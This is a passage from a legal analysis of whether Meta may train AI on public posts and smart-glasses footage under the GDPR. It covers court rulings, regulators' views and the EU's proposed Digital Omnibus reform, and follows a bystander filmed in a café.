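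The necessity step is harder to pass, because the training must serve the purpose and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it just as effectively. The EDPB considers the use of personal data unnecessary if a developer could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data. If some is needed, the amount must still be proportionate. For example, Meta needs pictures of cakes to teach an assistant about cakes, but it is less clear that Meta needs the face of the woman at the next table. Technical safeguards that make people harder to identify can help a company pass this step.

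The last step is to weigh the company's interests against those of the people whose data it uses. Regulators look at how sensitive the data is, how much of it the company uses, what could happen to people as a result, whether they are customers, and whether they are children or otherwise vulnerable. Benefits to these people count in the company's favour. Against the company, the EDPB counts people's interest in keeping control of their data, and it warns that large-scale, indiscriminate collection can make them feel watched.

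People's reasonable expectations play a key role in the balancing test. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself create such an expectation, and neither does full compliance with the GDPR's information duties. The EDPB considers whether the data was public, where it came from, what relationship the person has with the company, and whether the person knows the data is online. It also cites a 2023 judgment in which the CJEU doubted that Meta's interest in "product improvement" could override the interests of Facebook users, given the scale of the processing and how little users could expect it.

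If a company seems likely to fail the balancing test, it can still try to pass by adding safeguards that reduce the harm, but measures the GDPR already requires do not count. The EDPB's examples include replacing names in the training data with invented ones, waiting between collecting the data and using it so that people can object, and deleting data on request even where the law does not require it. Another example is an unconditional opt-out before training starts, which is close to the right that the Commission later proposed and the Council removed. A company may therefore need to offer such an opt-out today to pass the test, although no article of the GDPR requires one.

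The Opinion gives criteria but does not approve any company's training. It also says that a trained model can fall under the GDPR even though it contains only numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it about the people in its training set is insignificant.

### How Meta began training on public posts

Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public content from adults on Facebook and Instagram. In June it announced that it would start on 26 June. Meta paused the plan after the regulator raised concerns, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). In September the regulator asked the EDPB for the opinion, which the Board adopted in December.

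Meta then revised its plans and announced on 14 April 2025 that it would go ahead. Fortune's *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025), an Associated Press report, described the training material as public posts and comments by adult users. The material also included public photos, videos and sound recordings, and people's conversations with Meta's AI. Training was to begin on 27 May.

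The Irish regulator did not ban the training or declare it lawful. Its statement of 21 May listed improvements Meta had made on its recommendation, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form, a longer notice period, and filters on both the training data and the model's output. It also required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well these safeguards worked. noyb said that, as far as it knew, Meta's contacts with regulators had not led to any "green light". The statement is consistent with that, although the regulator clearly didn't consider the plan hopeless, since it reviewed it, asked for changes and then let it proceed.

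According to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) opened urgent proceedings shortly before the training was due to start. He intended to block training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months, but dropped the plan after the court in Cologne ruled, according to slides by the lawyer Moos (2025).

### Why the Cologne court let the training go ahead

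On 12 May 2025, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, applied to the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an injunction. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day. The association has published the judgment.

German courts make only a summary examination in urgent proceedings. Meta had to show that it needed the data, but the judges only had to find the necessary facts slightly more likely than not. The association had also limited its application to data that users had published, so the court did not decide whether Meta may train on people's exchanges with its AI assistant. Pictures taken for the glasses' assistant most resemble those exchanges.

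The court readily accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest. Meta wanted to offer an assistant that suited regional customs and could answer questions, help plan a holiday, and produce text, images and sound. The judges considered this aim specific enough and accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate.

The association disputed that the training data was necessary, suggesting that Meta could use anonymous or artificially generated data, or train only on people's exchanges with the AI. It also argued that Meta had to justify every item of data. The court found no sufficiently reliable alternative in the time available. It reasoned that if legitimate interest can justify AI training in principle, as the EDPB had accepted, courts must not set conditions that no developer could meet. It also relied on Meta's promise to remove some identifying details before training. The Hamburg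 commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, broadly agreed that the data was necessary but had doubts about particularly intrusive details such as number plates and credit card numbers.

Meta's position in the balancing test was much stronger because the posts were already public. Anyone could see them or find them through search engines, so the court thought that training would seldom cause new social or professional harm. The court still took the risks seriously. A model might memorise personal details and repeat them to a stranger, adults might have posted pictures of children, and Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent. Against these risks, the court gave weight to the EU's ambition, stated in the recitals of the AI Act, to become a world leader in trustworthy AI.

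The court found that users expected AI training only for material posted from 26 June 2024, the date Meta had first planned to start. The Hamburg commissioner preferred 27 May 2025. He also said that building a separate AI model that anyone can use is fundamentally different from improving an existing service, and that users would be less likely to expect it.

For older posts, the opt-out made up for users not expecting this use of their data. Users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private, and Meta informed them by email and in its apps. The judges found the form easy to use and said isolated reports of technical problems weren't enough to show that it didn't work. Meta also told the court that if someone objected later, it would leave their data out of future training, so the information would gradually fade from its models.

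People who appeared in someone else's posts had no such protection. If a woman's friend had posted a photo of her, only the friend could object or make the post private. Schools, businesses and other institutions could not object. The court acknowledged this gap but still decided in Meta's favour, because it considered the intrusion rather small once Meta had taken its precautions. It thought information about one person that appeared only once in an enormous dataset would probably not resurface in the model's answers.

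That part of the judgment is the most useful to Meta in a dispute about bystanders, but it is also one of the weaker parts. The court said that the EDPB had worked out the precautions over several months with Meta's project in mind, and saw no reason to depart from them. But the EDPB had offered them as examples for regulators to assess case by case, and had not tested whether Meta's versions worked.

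The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from their different services. The court rejected this argument too. In its view, putting partly de-identified posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training set does not combine data in the legal sense, because Meta does not link a person's data from one service to their data from the other.

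### Sensitive information in a training set

The Article 9 prohibition on using special category data is a serious problem for AI training, because a large collection of posts or pictures almost certainly contains some.

The CJEU has interpreted the prohibition broadly in several judgments that the Cologne court discussed. Information counts as health data if someone could deduce a person's state of health from it, even if the deduction is wrong. The company's intentions do not matter. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point, one sensitive item that no exception covers brings the whole set under the prohibition. Read literally, these judgments could make a collection of street photographs unlawful because it includes one recognisable patient outside a cancer clinic.

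One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The Cologne court applied it to users who wrote about their own health or politics in a public post, but not to people mentioned or shown in other users' posts, because nobody can waive this protection for someone else.

The Cologne court nevertheless allowed the training. It drew on a 2019 CJEU judgment that the prohibition applies to a search engine only after the person concerned has made a request and the operator has examined it. The court extended this to AI training that does not deliberately target sensitive data, so the person would first have to "activate" the prohibition by asking Meta to remove the information. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody could train generative AI on large datasets in the EU, which the legislators could hardly have wanted when they passed the AI Act.

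The practical argument is somewhat persuasive, but the comparison with search engines is doubtful. People can type their name into a search engine and see what comes up, but they cannot search Meta's training data, so they may never learn that it contains something they want removed. If they do, Meta may already have trained the model on it. The court said it might have to refer this point to the CJEU in a full trial, because the urgent procedure did not allow a referral.

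A face falls under Article 9 of the GDPR as biometric data only if a company's software processes it to identify someone, for instance by measuring its features and comparing them with a database of known faces. Training a model to describe "a woman drinking coffee" doesn't normally involve that. Software that only finds a face to cover it is also less likely to count as biometric processing under Article 9, provided it doesn't identify the person.

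Even if the woman's face were blurred, her hospital wristband could reveal something about her health, and a friend might recognise her from her clothes and the café.

### Objections from noyb and consumer groups

noyb sent Meta a formal demand to stop in May 2025. It argued that Meta should simply ask for consent, and that if even 10% of its users agreed, it would have enough data to learn European languages. It added that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built better models without access to social media data. Meta's spokesperson replied that noyb's arguments were "wrong on the facts and the law" and that users could object at any time, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025).

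noyb's point about necessity is a good one, since the test asks whether a less intrusive method would work as well. The figure of 10% is only an estimate, though, and the people who agree might not be typical of a country's users. Asking users would also do little for anyone else in their pictures, since users cannot consent on other people's behalf.

Max Schrems, noyb's founder, also pointed out that the CJEU had already refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for targeted advertising. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) made the same comparison in a letter to Meta, arguing that people who had shared their data earlier could not have expected AI training. Targeted advertising differs from training in that it builds a profile of each user to influence that person, while training seeks general patterns. But the argument about expectations applies to both, and the Cologne court accepted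 it for posts from before June 2024. Unlike the campaigners, the court thought an opt-out was a sufficient remedy.

The Norwegian letter also criticised Meta for not publishing its full balancing test, which made the test hard to challenge, and raised the problem of people who appear in other users' pictures, including children and people without an account. The Hamburg commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) confirms that an objection does not cover photos of you on other people's accounts, so you have to ask the account holder to object or to delete the picture. Meta has a separate form for people without an account, but it covers data from the wider internet and from other companies, and it requires more details and supporting documents.

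German consumer groups continue to criticise the court's reasoning on sensitive data. *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, a report for the national federation of consumer organisations, Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, argues that such reasoning reverses the law's protective logic, contradicts the CJEU's case law and leaves individuals defenceless.

### Later cases

The Cologne judgment can no longer be appealed, as the law firm Loschelder (2025) explained, but it only settles the request for an injunction. noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) said that a full trial could still reach a different result. The consumer association's lawyer later told Computer Weekly that the association was considering whether to pursue the case. Gretchen Scott of the law firm Goodwin told the same publication that the legal position would stay uncertain until the CJEU ruled on it.

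A Dutch foundation, Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie (SOMI), applied to another German court, the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court. The court rejected the application on 12 August 2025 because the matter was not urgent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected emergency application by Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie*. The decision is therefore very weak evidence about whether the training was lawful, although people sometimes cite it as a second victory for Meta's legal basis.

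In the United States, Facebook and Instagram users have accused Meta of violating an Illinois biometric data law by taking facial data from their photos to train AI. Meta has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the users cannot show that it used their specific photos, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. The case does not involve the GDPR, but a bystander in Europe would have the same difficulty showing that Meta used footage of them. The Amsterdam case of November 2026 is more relevant because it concerns both the GDPR and recordings from the glasses.

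### How glasses footage differs from public posts

If the man in the café posts his birthday clip publicly on Instagram, the Cologne reasoning applies to it just as it does to any other video, even though he filmed it with glasses. The woman would be in the same position as anyone else who appears in another user's post. The reasoning applies much less well to pictures that the glasses take for the AI assistant.

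The main difference is that Facebook users had chosen to make their posts public, including any photos of other people, whereas nobody has published the assistant's picture of the cake with the woman behind it. If Meta uses that picture for training, contractors may see a scene that otherwise only the people in the café would have seen. Meta could not argue, as it did in Cologne, that it was only adding another use of public material. Nor could it rely on the exception for sensitive data that people have made public themselves, because a person does not make their health or religion public by having breakfast in a café.

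The woman's expectations also count against Meta. The Cologne court inferred users' expectations from an announcement about their own posts on a service they had joined. She may have no Meta account and may not know the picture exists. Meta could again argue that it is improving the assistant that took the picture, which is closer to ordinary product improvement than building a separate model from old Facebook posts. But that argument does not help much with someone who never used the product.

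Meta also told its users what it planned to do. PPC Land (2025) published an English translation of the Schleswig judgment, which quotes Meta's notice that it would use public "information you've shared in Meta products since you created your account". The notice was clear, though one can criticise how many years of posts it covers. The court could accept Meta's use of older posts because users had a chance to object before training. Meta cannot email an unknown woman whom the glasses film in a café, and the glasses' recording light would not tell her about AI training. Without a notice, she has no realistic chance to object before training.

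The lack of an opt-out for bystanders would not necessarily decide a case, since the Cologne court accepted the same gap for people in other users' posts. But its reason was that it considered the intrusion small, largely because the posts were already public. With assistant pictures, Meta's case would depend much more on its other precautions, especially whether it actually removes faces before training. Only the wearer can switch off the storage of future pictures, so the woman would have to object to Meta about a picture she has probably never seen.

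Meta might also struggle to show that using the footage is necessary. Ego4D collected its first-person video from people who had agreed to take part, so a less intrusive method exists. Meta could reply that volunteers do not ask real customers' questions, and that a few thousand hours of video are not enough for a product with millions of users. It would then have to explain why it could not recruit more volunteers or remove bystanders from the images it uses.

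## What would the reform change in the rules on AI training?

The reform would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, which many already do. It would also create an exception for sensitive information that ends up in training data by accident, which is probably the bigger legal change because the GDPR has no such exception today. The Commission and the Council want both provisions but disagree about the safeguards. They also disagree about the definition of personal data, which the Commission proposed to narrow and the Council would keep as it is.

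The Commission's proposal is document COM(2025) 837. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February working paper, reproduces the relevant articles with early edits. The Council's negotiating mandate is document ST 14756/26.

### The Commission's Article 88c

Article 88c covers processing that a company needs for its own interests "in the context of the development and operation" of an AI system or model. Development includes training, testing and validation, and operation means running the finished product. In the café example, the article would apply when Meta's AI analyses the picture of the cake to answer the man's question, and again if Meta trains a model on that picture. The phrase "in the context of" is loose and could also cover related work, such as contractors labelling the picture.

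Such processing "may be pursued for legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), "where appropriate". AI developers could invoke legitimate interest under this wording, but it doesn't establish that any particular developer has met the conditions. In a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law, the Commission added that a controller must still meet all the other conditions of Article 6(1)(f) and the rest of the GDPR.

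Article 88c also includes a balancing test, which the Commission took almost word for word from the current Article 6(1)(f), whose text Thomas Helbing's *Legitimate Interests (Article 6(1)(f) GDPR)* reproduces. A company cannot rely on legitimate interest where the person's interests or fundamental rights override its own, "in particular where the data subject is a child". The article therefore does not prohibit training on children's data. If a six-year-old were sitting at the next table instead of the woman, Meta would have to give the child's interests more weight, as it must today.

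A further exception applies where other EU or national laws "explicitly require consent". The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, reads this as letting each member state require consent for AI development, and criticises it for undermining EU-wide rules. The wording supports that reading, since it is not limited to laws already in force. Meta might then need consent to train on a picture from one country but not on the same kind of picture from another. One existing EU rule already generally requires companies to get consent before reading data from someone's device, but it would not help the woman much, because the device belongs to the man.

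The provision is poorly drafted. It joins the exception for consent laws to the balancing test with "and", so a company could argue that it loses legitimate interest as a legal basis only if both apply. Then the woman's interests would not count in a country without a consent law. Judging by the recital, the Commission is very unlikely to have meant this, but the negotiators would do well to correct the wording.

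The last part of Article 88c would require companies to limit the personal data they use when choosing sources and during training and testing, tell people more about the processing, and give them an unconditional right to object. Companies would also have to protect any personal data that remains in the model. The draft wording is "protect against non-disclosure" of this data, which is the opposite of what the Commission must have intended. These safeguards are duties, because the article makes all such processing subject to appropriate safeguards. They are also factors in the balancing test, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

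### What the Council kept, dropped and added

After the April draft rejected Article 88c, the Council for a time explained legitimate interest only in the recitals. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) points out that recitals can influence how courts interpret a law but are not binding as its articles are. Industry groups complained in their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital would not give businesses the certainty they needed. In September, under Ireland's presidency of the Council, a leaked draft restored the provision as Article 88bis.

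According to Cornelißen's summary of the mandate, Article 88bis keeps the central permission, which lets companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), without asking for consent.

The September draft dropped most of the Commission's specific protections. ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, says in its statement *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft no longer included those on children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. ETUCE calls the loss of the provision on children an "exclusion". That overstates the change, because the provision only repeated that children's interests deserve particular weight, and ETUCE acknowledges that the corresponding words in Article 6(1)(f) remain.

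Data minimisation and transparency also remain general duties under Article 5 of the GDPR. Compared with the Commission's proposal, people would lose only the protections that went beyond those duties. The woman could have argued under Article 88c that Meta owed her *enhanced* transparency because it was training AI, but under Article 88bis she would have to rely on the ordinary rules.

The Council added references to Article 21, on the right to object, and Article 24, which requires controllers to take suitable measures to comply with the GDPR and be able to show that they have. noyb says these articles apply anyway, which is correct for training that relies on legitimate interest. However, Cornelißen reports that the Council wants the right to object to apply to AI processing on any legal basis. This could extend the right to processing based on a contract, which Article 21 does not currently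 cover.

### Sensitive data left in the training set

Article 9 is a more serious obstacle to AI training than Article 6 because it has no general balancing test. The Cologne court avoided this obstacle by making a doubtful comparison to search engines. The reform would replace that comparison with a written exception.

Under the Commission's proposal, a company must take measures to avoid collecting special category data. If the company still finds such data in the training data or the model, it must remove that data. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the company must instead keep the data out of the AI's outputs and away from third parties.

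Suppose a contractor labelling the picture of the cake notices the woman's hospital wristband. If Meta has not yet trained on the picture, it can delete the file. If it has, removing the picture's influence might mean rebuilding the model, which the Commission gives as an example of disproportionate effort. Meta could then keep using the model as long as it effectively prevented the model from revealing the information. The woman is therefore much better protected if Meta checks its data before training.

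A weakness of this exception is that a company must remove data only after identifying it, so a company that searches less thoroughly will have less to delete. The duty to avoid collecting such data limits the problem, and the Commission's recital calls for appropriate measures throughout the life of the AI system. But the proposal does not specify how thorough a search must be. For pictures from smart glasses, a regulator would have to decide whether software that looks for obvious cases, such as hospital signs and religious clothing, is enough, or whether people must also check a sample.

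The exception does not apply if the company needs the sensitive data for its purpose. For example, Meta could not rely on it to build a feature that recognises people by their faces, because that requires biometric data. The exception also does not provide a legal basis under Article 6, so Meta would still have to pass the legitimate interest test for the picture with the wristband.

The Council accepts the exception for data that is in the training set only incidentally and that the company did not collect on purpose. According to Cornelißen, the Council's version would require a company to delete any such data it finds unless deletion is technically impossible. That would be stricter than the Commission's "disproportionate effort" condition, which also allows a company to argue that deletion would cost too much.

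The industry letter welcomed the Council's decision to keep this exception but criticized the loss of Article 88c. AI developers have good reason to value the exception, because they can already argue under Article 6 that their interests outweigh a person's, but they can't rely on that argument under Article 9.

### When does information stop being personal data?

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so changing the definition can remove all of a company's duties under it, including the balancing test. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for a company that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could.

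A hospital might *pseudonymise* its patient records by replacing the names with codes and keeping a list that matches the codes to the names. If it gave the coded records to a software company that could not obtain the list, the records would remain personal data for the hospital but not for the company.

Inside Privacy traces this approach to the CJEU's *SRB* judgment (C-413/23). In *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, the law firm Noerr considers the approach right in principle. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

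The Commission also wanted the power to adopt criteria for deciding when pseudonymised data is no longer personal for certain companies. A company could use its compliance with the criteria as part of its evidence that nobody could be identified from the data. The EDPB would have had eight weeks to give its opinion on draft criteria.

The Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add a narrower rule on pseudonymised data, according to White's report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Under the new Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned. The EDPB, rather than the Commission, would explain what good pseudonymisation requires. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* argues that the Council has kept the definition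 only on the surface, since the new rule is also meant to make AI training easier.

The two versions differ when a company passes the data on. In the Commission's version, if the software company gave the coded records to an insurer that could identify the patients, the records would become personal data only for the insurer. Under Article 25a, handing over the records would count as processing personal data, so the software company would have to consider the insurer's ability to identify the patients. The Council of the EU (2026) added a paragraph on such transfers in June, when the article was still numbered 29a.

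Article 25a also keeps the GDPR in force for processors, so a contractor labelling pictures on Meta's instructions would still have to comply even if it did not have the names of the people shown.

Article 25a would change little for the picture of the woman. Removing the man's account number from the file does not pseudonymise her, because her face still shows who she is. The Commission's version would make it easier for Meta to argue that the picture falls outside the GDPR. Its recital treats identification as unlikely where the law prohibits it, so Meta could claim that it cannot identify her because the GDPR forbids it to run face recognition on her picture. A regulator would probably reject this circular argument, since the GDPR can forbid face recognition on the picture only if it covers the picture.

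### Could a company call its AI training research?

The Commission also proposed a broad definition of scientific research that includes technological development and allows a commercial aim. A company reusing data for such research would not have to show that the new purpose was compatible with the original one. If informing people individually were impossible or took disproportionate effort, the company could publish the information instead.

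This could help Meta with one of its main problems, its inability to contact the woman. But the definition also requires research to aim at increasing society's general knowledge and to follow ethical standards. Improving a commercial assistant and keeping the results secret would not obviously qualify. In February, the Council's draft added that a company's own description of its work as research should not be enough, and referred to the principle that people consent to taking part in research. Ego4D, whose participants agreed to wear cameras, fits this idea of research much better than pictures taken by Meta's customers.

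### The main rules compared

| Rule | Present law | Commission's proposal | Council's mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Available under Article 6(1)(f), which does not mention AI | Article 88c expressly allows it for developing and operating AI | Article 88bis expressly allows it for developing and operating AI |
| Balancing test | Article 6(1)(f) requires it | Article 88c repeats it | It applies through the reference to Article 6(1)(f), though noyb disputes this |
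| Children | Their interests deserve particular weight | Article 88c repeats this | The September draft dropped the repetition, but Article 6(1)(f) still applies |
| Laws that require consent | They apply alongside the GDPR | They take priority over Article 88c | The rule on consent for reading data from devices stays, with more exceptions |
| Safeguards for AI | General duties, such as data minimisation and transparency | Specific duties on data minimisation, transparency and data left in models | A reference to the general duties in Article 24 |
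| Right to object | Article 21, with exceptions for the company | Unconditional | Article 21, with exceptions for the company |
| Special category data left in training data | Needs an existing Article 9 exception | New exception: avoid it, remove it, or block it if removal takes disproportionate effort | New exception for incidental data: remove it, or block it if removal is technically impossible |
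| Definition of personal data | Covers anyone identified or identifiable | Depends on whether the company holding the data can identify the person | Unchanged |
| Pseudonymised data | Courts decide case by case | The Commission may adopt criteria | Article 25a sets a rule and the EDPB gives guidance |

### Would the balancing test survive?

noyb maintains that Article 88bis would make processing for AI lawful automatically. In noyb's *KI* (2026), which it published about the September draft, it argued that companies would no longer have to weigh interests in each case. It also predicted that the weighing would favour AI in almost every case. These are different objections. If noyb is right about the first, there is nothing left to weigh. The second accepts that the test survives but expects people to lose. Other campaigners call the provision a "Pauschalerlaubnis", or blanket permission,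 according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

Osborne Clarke, by contrast, expects Article 88c of the Commission's text to help a company only with the first step of the test, by confirming that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. The company would still have to show that it needs the data and that its interests prevail. Cornelißen reads the Council's text the same way.

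The strongest evidence for this view is the reference to Article 6(1)(f). That provision includes balancing, so a company cannot rely on it without doing the balancing. The Commission's version is even clearer because it repeats the condition. In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the think tank CERRE likewise sees legal certainty as the main benefit. It welcomes the confirmation that consent is not the only basis for large-scale training, but warns that parts of the reform could create new uncertainty.

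noyb's reading has some support too. A company could argue that legislators would not add an article merely to repeat what the GDPR already allows, so Article 88bis must make AI training easier to justify. The loss of the Commission's specific safeguards would strengthen that argument. The digital rights network EDRi takes a more careful position in EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026). It accepts that legitimate interest can justify AI training if a company applies the test properly, but warns that Article 88c "could be read as creating a presumption of legality". ETUCE makes a similar point about Article 88bis.

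So "automatically" is too strong a description of the text, but EDRi's concern is reasonable. The difference between the two readings is clearer if the woman in the café complains to a regulator about Meta training on her picture.

If the article only confirms existing practice, the regulator would accept that Meta has a legitimate interest in improving its assistant. Meta would still have to explain why it needs pictures of bystanders when it could pay volunteers, and why its interest outweighs that of someone who did not know the picture was taken. The reform would spare Meta only from showing that its interest is legitimate, which is the easiest part of its case and one the Cologne court accepted readily. The EDPB also warns against choosing legitimate interest automatically as a legal basis in its *Guidelines 1/2024*.

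If the article creates a presumption, the regulator would assume that Meta may use the picture unless the woman showed that her case was exceptional, perhaps because she is hiding from a violent former partner. If she simply did not want her face to reach an AI company through a stranger's glasses, she would probably lose. She would also need facts about the training that only Meta has, whereas the GDPR currently requires Meta to show that it complies.

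A court could also keep the balancing test but give more weight to AI development, which seems the most likely effect. The Cologne court already counted the EU's ambitions for AI in Meta's favour, but it had to take them from the recitals of another law. With Article 88bis, it could cite the GDPR itself. The Commission's recitals would also support this, since they link AI to economic growth and include benefits to society among the things companies should consider. But they also include people's reasonable expectations, based on their relationship with the company, and the woman has no relationship with Meta.

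The disagreement also covers old data, as noyb fears that companies could train AI on chats and posts from decades ago. An obstacle to this is the GDPR's test of whether a new use of data is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. The Commission's recital preserves that test by keeping all the GDPR's other principles in place. EDRi still expects Article 88c to weaken the test in practice, because companies could treat permission to train AI as permission to reuse any data they already hold.

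The CJEU would ultimately decide what the article means. It interprets the GDPR in light of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data, so it would probably resist a reading that ignored individual circumstances. But such a judgment could take years, and companies could train many models in the meantime. The negotiators could prevent most of the dispute by stating in the article that a company must still prove that the processing is necessary and weigh the interests in each case.

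## Could a filmed person keep their image out of AI training?

A bystander usually could not keep their image out of AI training unless the company removes people from its pictures first. The woman in the café has a right to object, but she can use it only if she notices the glasses, finds out that Meta has a picture of her and can tell Meta which one. The Commission's proposed unconditional right would make objecting easier, but it would not help her with any of those steps. After training, it would be hard for her to prove that Meta had used the picture and for Meta to remove its influence from the model.

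### Noticing the glasses

The white light on Meta's glasses warns the woman only if she sees it and knows what it means. In HateAid's survey, most adults did not recognise the signal, and most could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. The second result may matter more, because someone who thinks the glasses are ordinary has no reason to look for a light.

How far these results apply to a real café depends on what HateAid showed respondents. A blinking light on a stranger's glasses may be easier to interpret than a picture of the light, but survey respondents also pay more attention than café customers.

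Hamburg's data protection authority tested the glasses and found the recording light "nicht gut erkennbar" (hard to make out), according to *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (Nicolaus, 2026). The authority examined the first two generations of Ray-Ban Meta glasses and found the problem in many surroundings, especially outdoors in sunshine, according to the blog post *Wer erkannt wird* (2026). Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, says in *Smart glasses* that people's rights are harder to use if the recording is hard to notice.

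Germany's Federal Network Agency, by contrast, considers recording recognisable because of the light, and so sees no basis at present for banning the glasses (Nicolaus, 2026, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*). Part of the difference may be that the agency was considering whether it could take a product off the market. Most people in the street can still miss a light that is visible enough to keep the glasses from counting as a hidden camera.

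Wearers can also interfere with the light. The Hamburg authority found that the glasses checked for a covered light only at the start of a video, so a wearer could begin filming and then tape over it. Meta has since changed the software, and TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* reported that the change worked. A software update may do less against hardware tampering. Schmidt (2026), in *Die Zukunft des Sehens?*, cites media reports that someone with a little technical skill can disable the light permanently.

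All of this concerns ordinary photos and videos, but newer models leave the light off for AI features. Even a brighter, tamper-proof light would therefore not alert the woman to the assistant's picture of the cake, which is the picture Meta is most likely to use for training.

She could try to detect the glasses. Antizuck, a $3 phone app, scans for their Bluetooth signals and reached third place among paid apps in Apple's App Store in summer 2026. Pero (2026) tried it on a pair of Ray-Ban Metas and reported in *The Viral Smart Glasses-Sniffing App Is Informative, but Anticlimactic* that it works "at least sometimes". But a Bluetooth signal only shows that glasses are nearby. In a busy café, she still wouldn't know who was wearing them, whether they were recording or whether Meta was receiving anything.

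### Finding out that Meta has the picture

When people learn that they were filmed with smart glasses, it is often because the footage is online. WeMove Europe's petition *Don’t let smart glasses secretly record us* (2026) tells the story of Toluwa, who thought she was having an ordinary conversation with a stranger. She found out that he had been wearing Meta glasses when friends began sending her the video, which had more than 200,000 views.

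Toluwa at least had a video to point to. Nobody publishes the pictures that the glasses take for the assistant, so no friend will come across the one of the woman behind the cake. This spares her embarrassment but also removes the most likely way for her to learn that the picture exists.

Sardeli told Soares that a bystander who does notice the glasses would have to walk up to the wearer and ask him to delete the footage. That might work for the birthday clip if he is friendly and has not yet shared it. It works less well for the assistant's picture, which is not in his photo album, so he may sincerely say he hasn't taken one.

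She can also ask Meta whether it is processing her data and request a copy, under Article 15 of the GDPR. A company normally has a month to answer. But Meta does not know her name or which of its stored pictures she is in. Under Articles 11 and 12, a company may refuse such a request if it can show that it cannot identify the person, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. The company does not have to collect extra data just to recognise people.

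The woman could give Meta the café's address, the time and a description of her red coat. This might be enough to find the picture if the man had switched on location services and Meta kept the location with the picture. If not, someone would have to look through an enormous number of pictures for one of a woman in a red coat.

Face recognition would be faster, but it would create a new privacy problem. Meta would need a photo of the woman to compare with the faces in its collection. She could agree to Meta processing her biometric data, but the other people in those pictures have not agreed to it processing theirs. Rijo reported that the Hamburg authority found tables for face data in the Meta AI app, all of them empty. Meta may therefore have prepared for some form of face recognition, but the tables do not show that it could search its training data for a bystander.

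If Meta covers faces before the pictures leave the glasses, as it told the Amsterdam court, a search for the filmed person's face would find nothing. That would be good for her privacy, but she could not know whether her own face had been covered.

### Objecting under Article 21

Even if the woman manages to identify the picture, she still needs personal grounds to object under Article 21, and the GDPR does not define what counts. Hiding from a violent former partner would clearly qualify. A patient filmed outside a clinic would also have a good case. It is less certain that the woman could object simply because she does not want a technology company to use her face.

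Once she has given such grounds, Meta usually needs *compelling* reasons of its own to continue. This standard is stricter than the ordinary weighing of interests that originally allowed the training. A commercial interest that justified using the whole dataset may not be compelling when only one picture of one person is at issue.

While Meta is considering the objection, she can require it to restrict the processing under Article 18. Meta may then keep the picture but may not use it without her consent, except for a few purposes such as legal claims. If she doesn't ask for this in the same letter, the picture could go into a training run while Meta is still deciding. If her objection succeeds, Article 17 entitles her to have the picture erased.

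Meta would have some difficulty defending a refusal. A model trained on a very large number of pictures would hardly be worse without this one, so Meta could not plausibly claim to need it. Meta could say that finding and removing single pictures is expensive, but that expense is not obviously a compelling reason to override a right. It would do better to dispute her grounds, arguing that she has described a general dislike of AI and nothing particular to her situation.

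The Commission's unconditional right to object would have avoided that dispute because the woman would not have needed to give grounds, whereas under the Council's version she still would.

For many people, this difference decides whether they have a case. In a survey by the German industry association Bitkom, which Schmidt cites, 76% did not want others to record them with smart glasses. In France, 67% of the 2,128 adults whom the data protection authority CNIL surveyed online in January 2026 saw the glasses as a privacy risk, according to CNIL's *Smart glasses*. Neither survey measured opposition to AI training specifically, but both suggest that unease about the glasses is common. Most of these people presumably have no special reason to object, such as being in hiding or leaving a clinic, and Article 21 may not accept a simple preference not to be filmed.

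If Meta never had a valid legal basis for training on pictures of bystanders, the woman can demand erasure or complain to a data protection authority instead of objecting. Neither requires her to describe her situation. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs HateAid, also told Soares about the option to complain, but stressed that the person filmed must still discover the recording and challenge it.

### Would an unconditional right help someone who never finds out?

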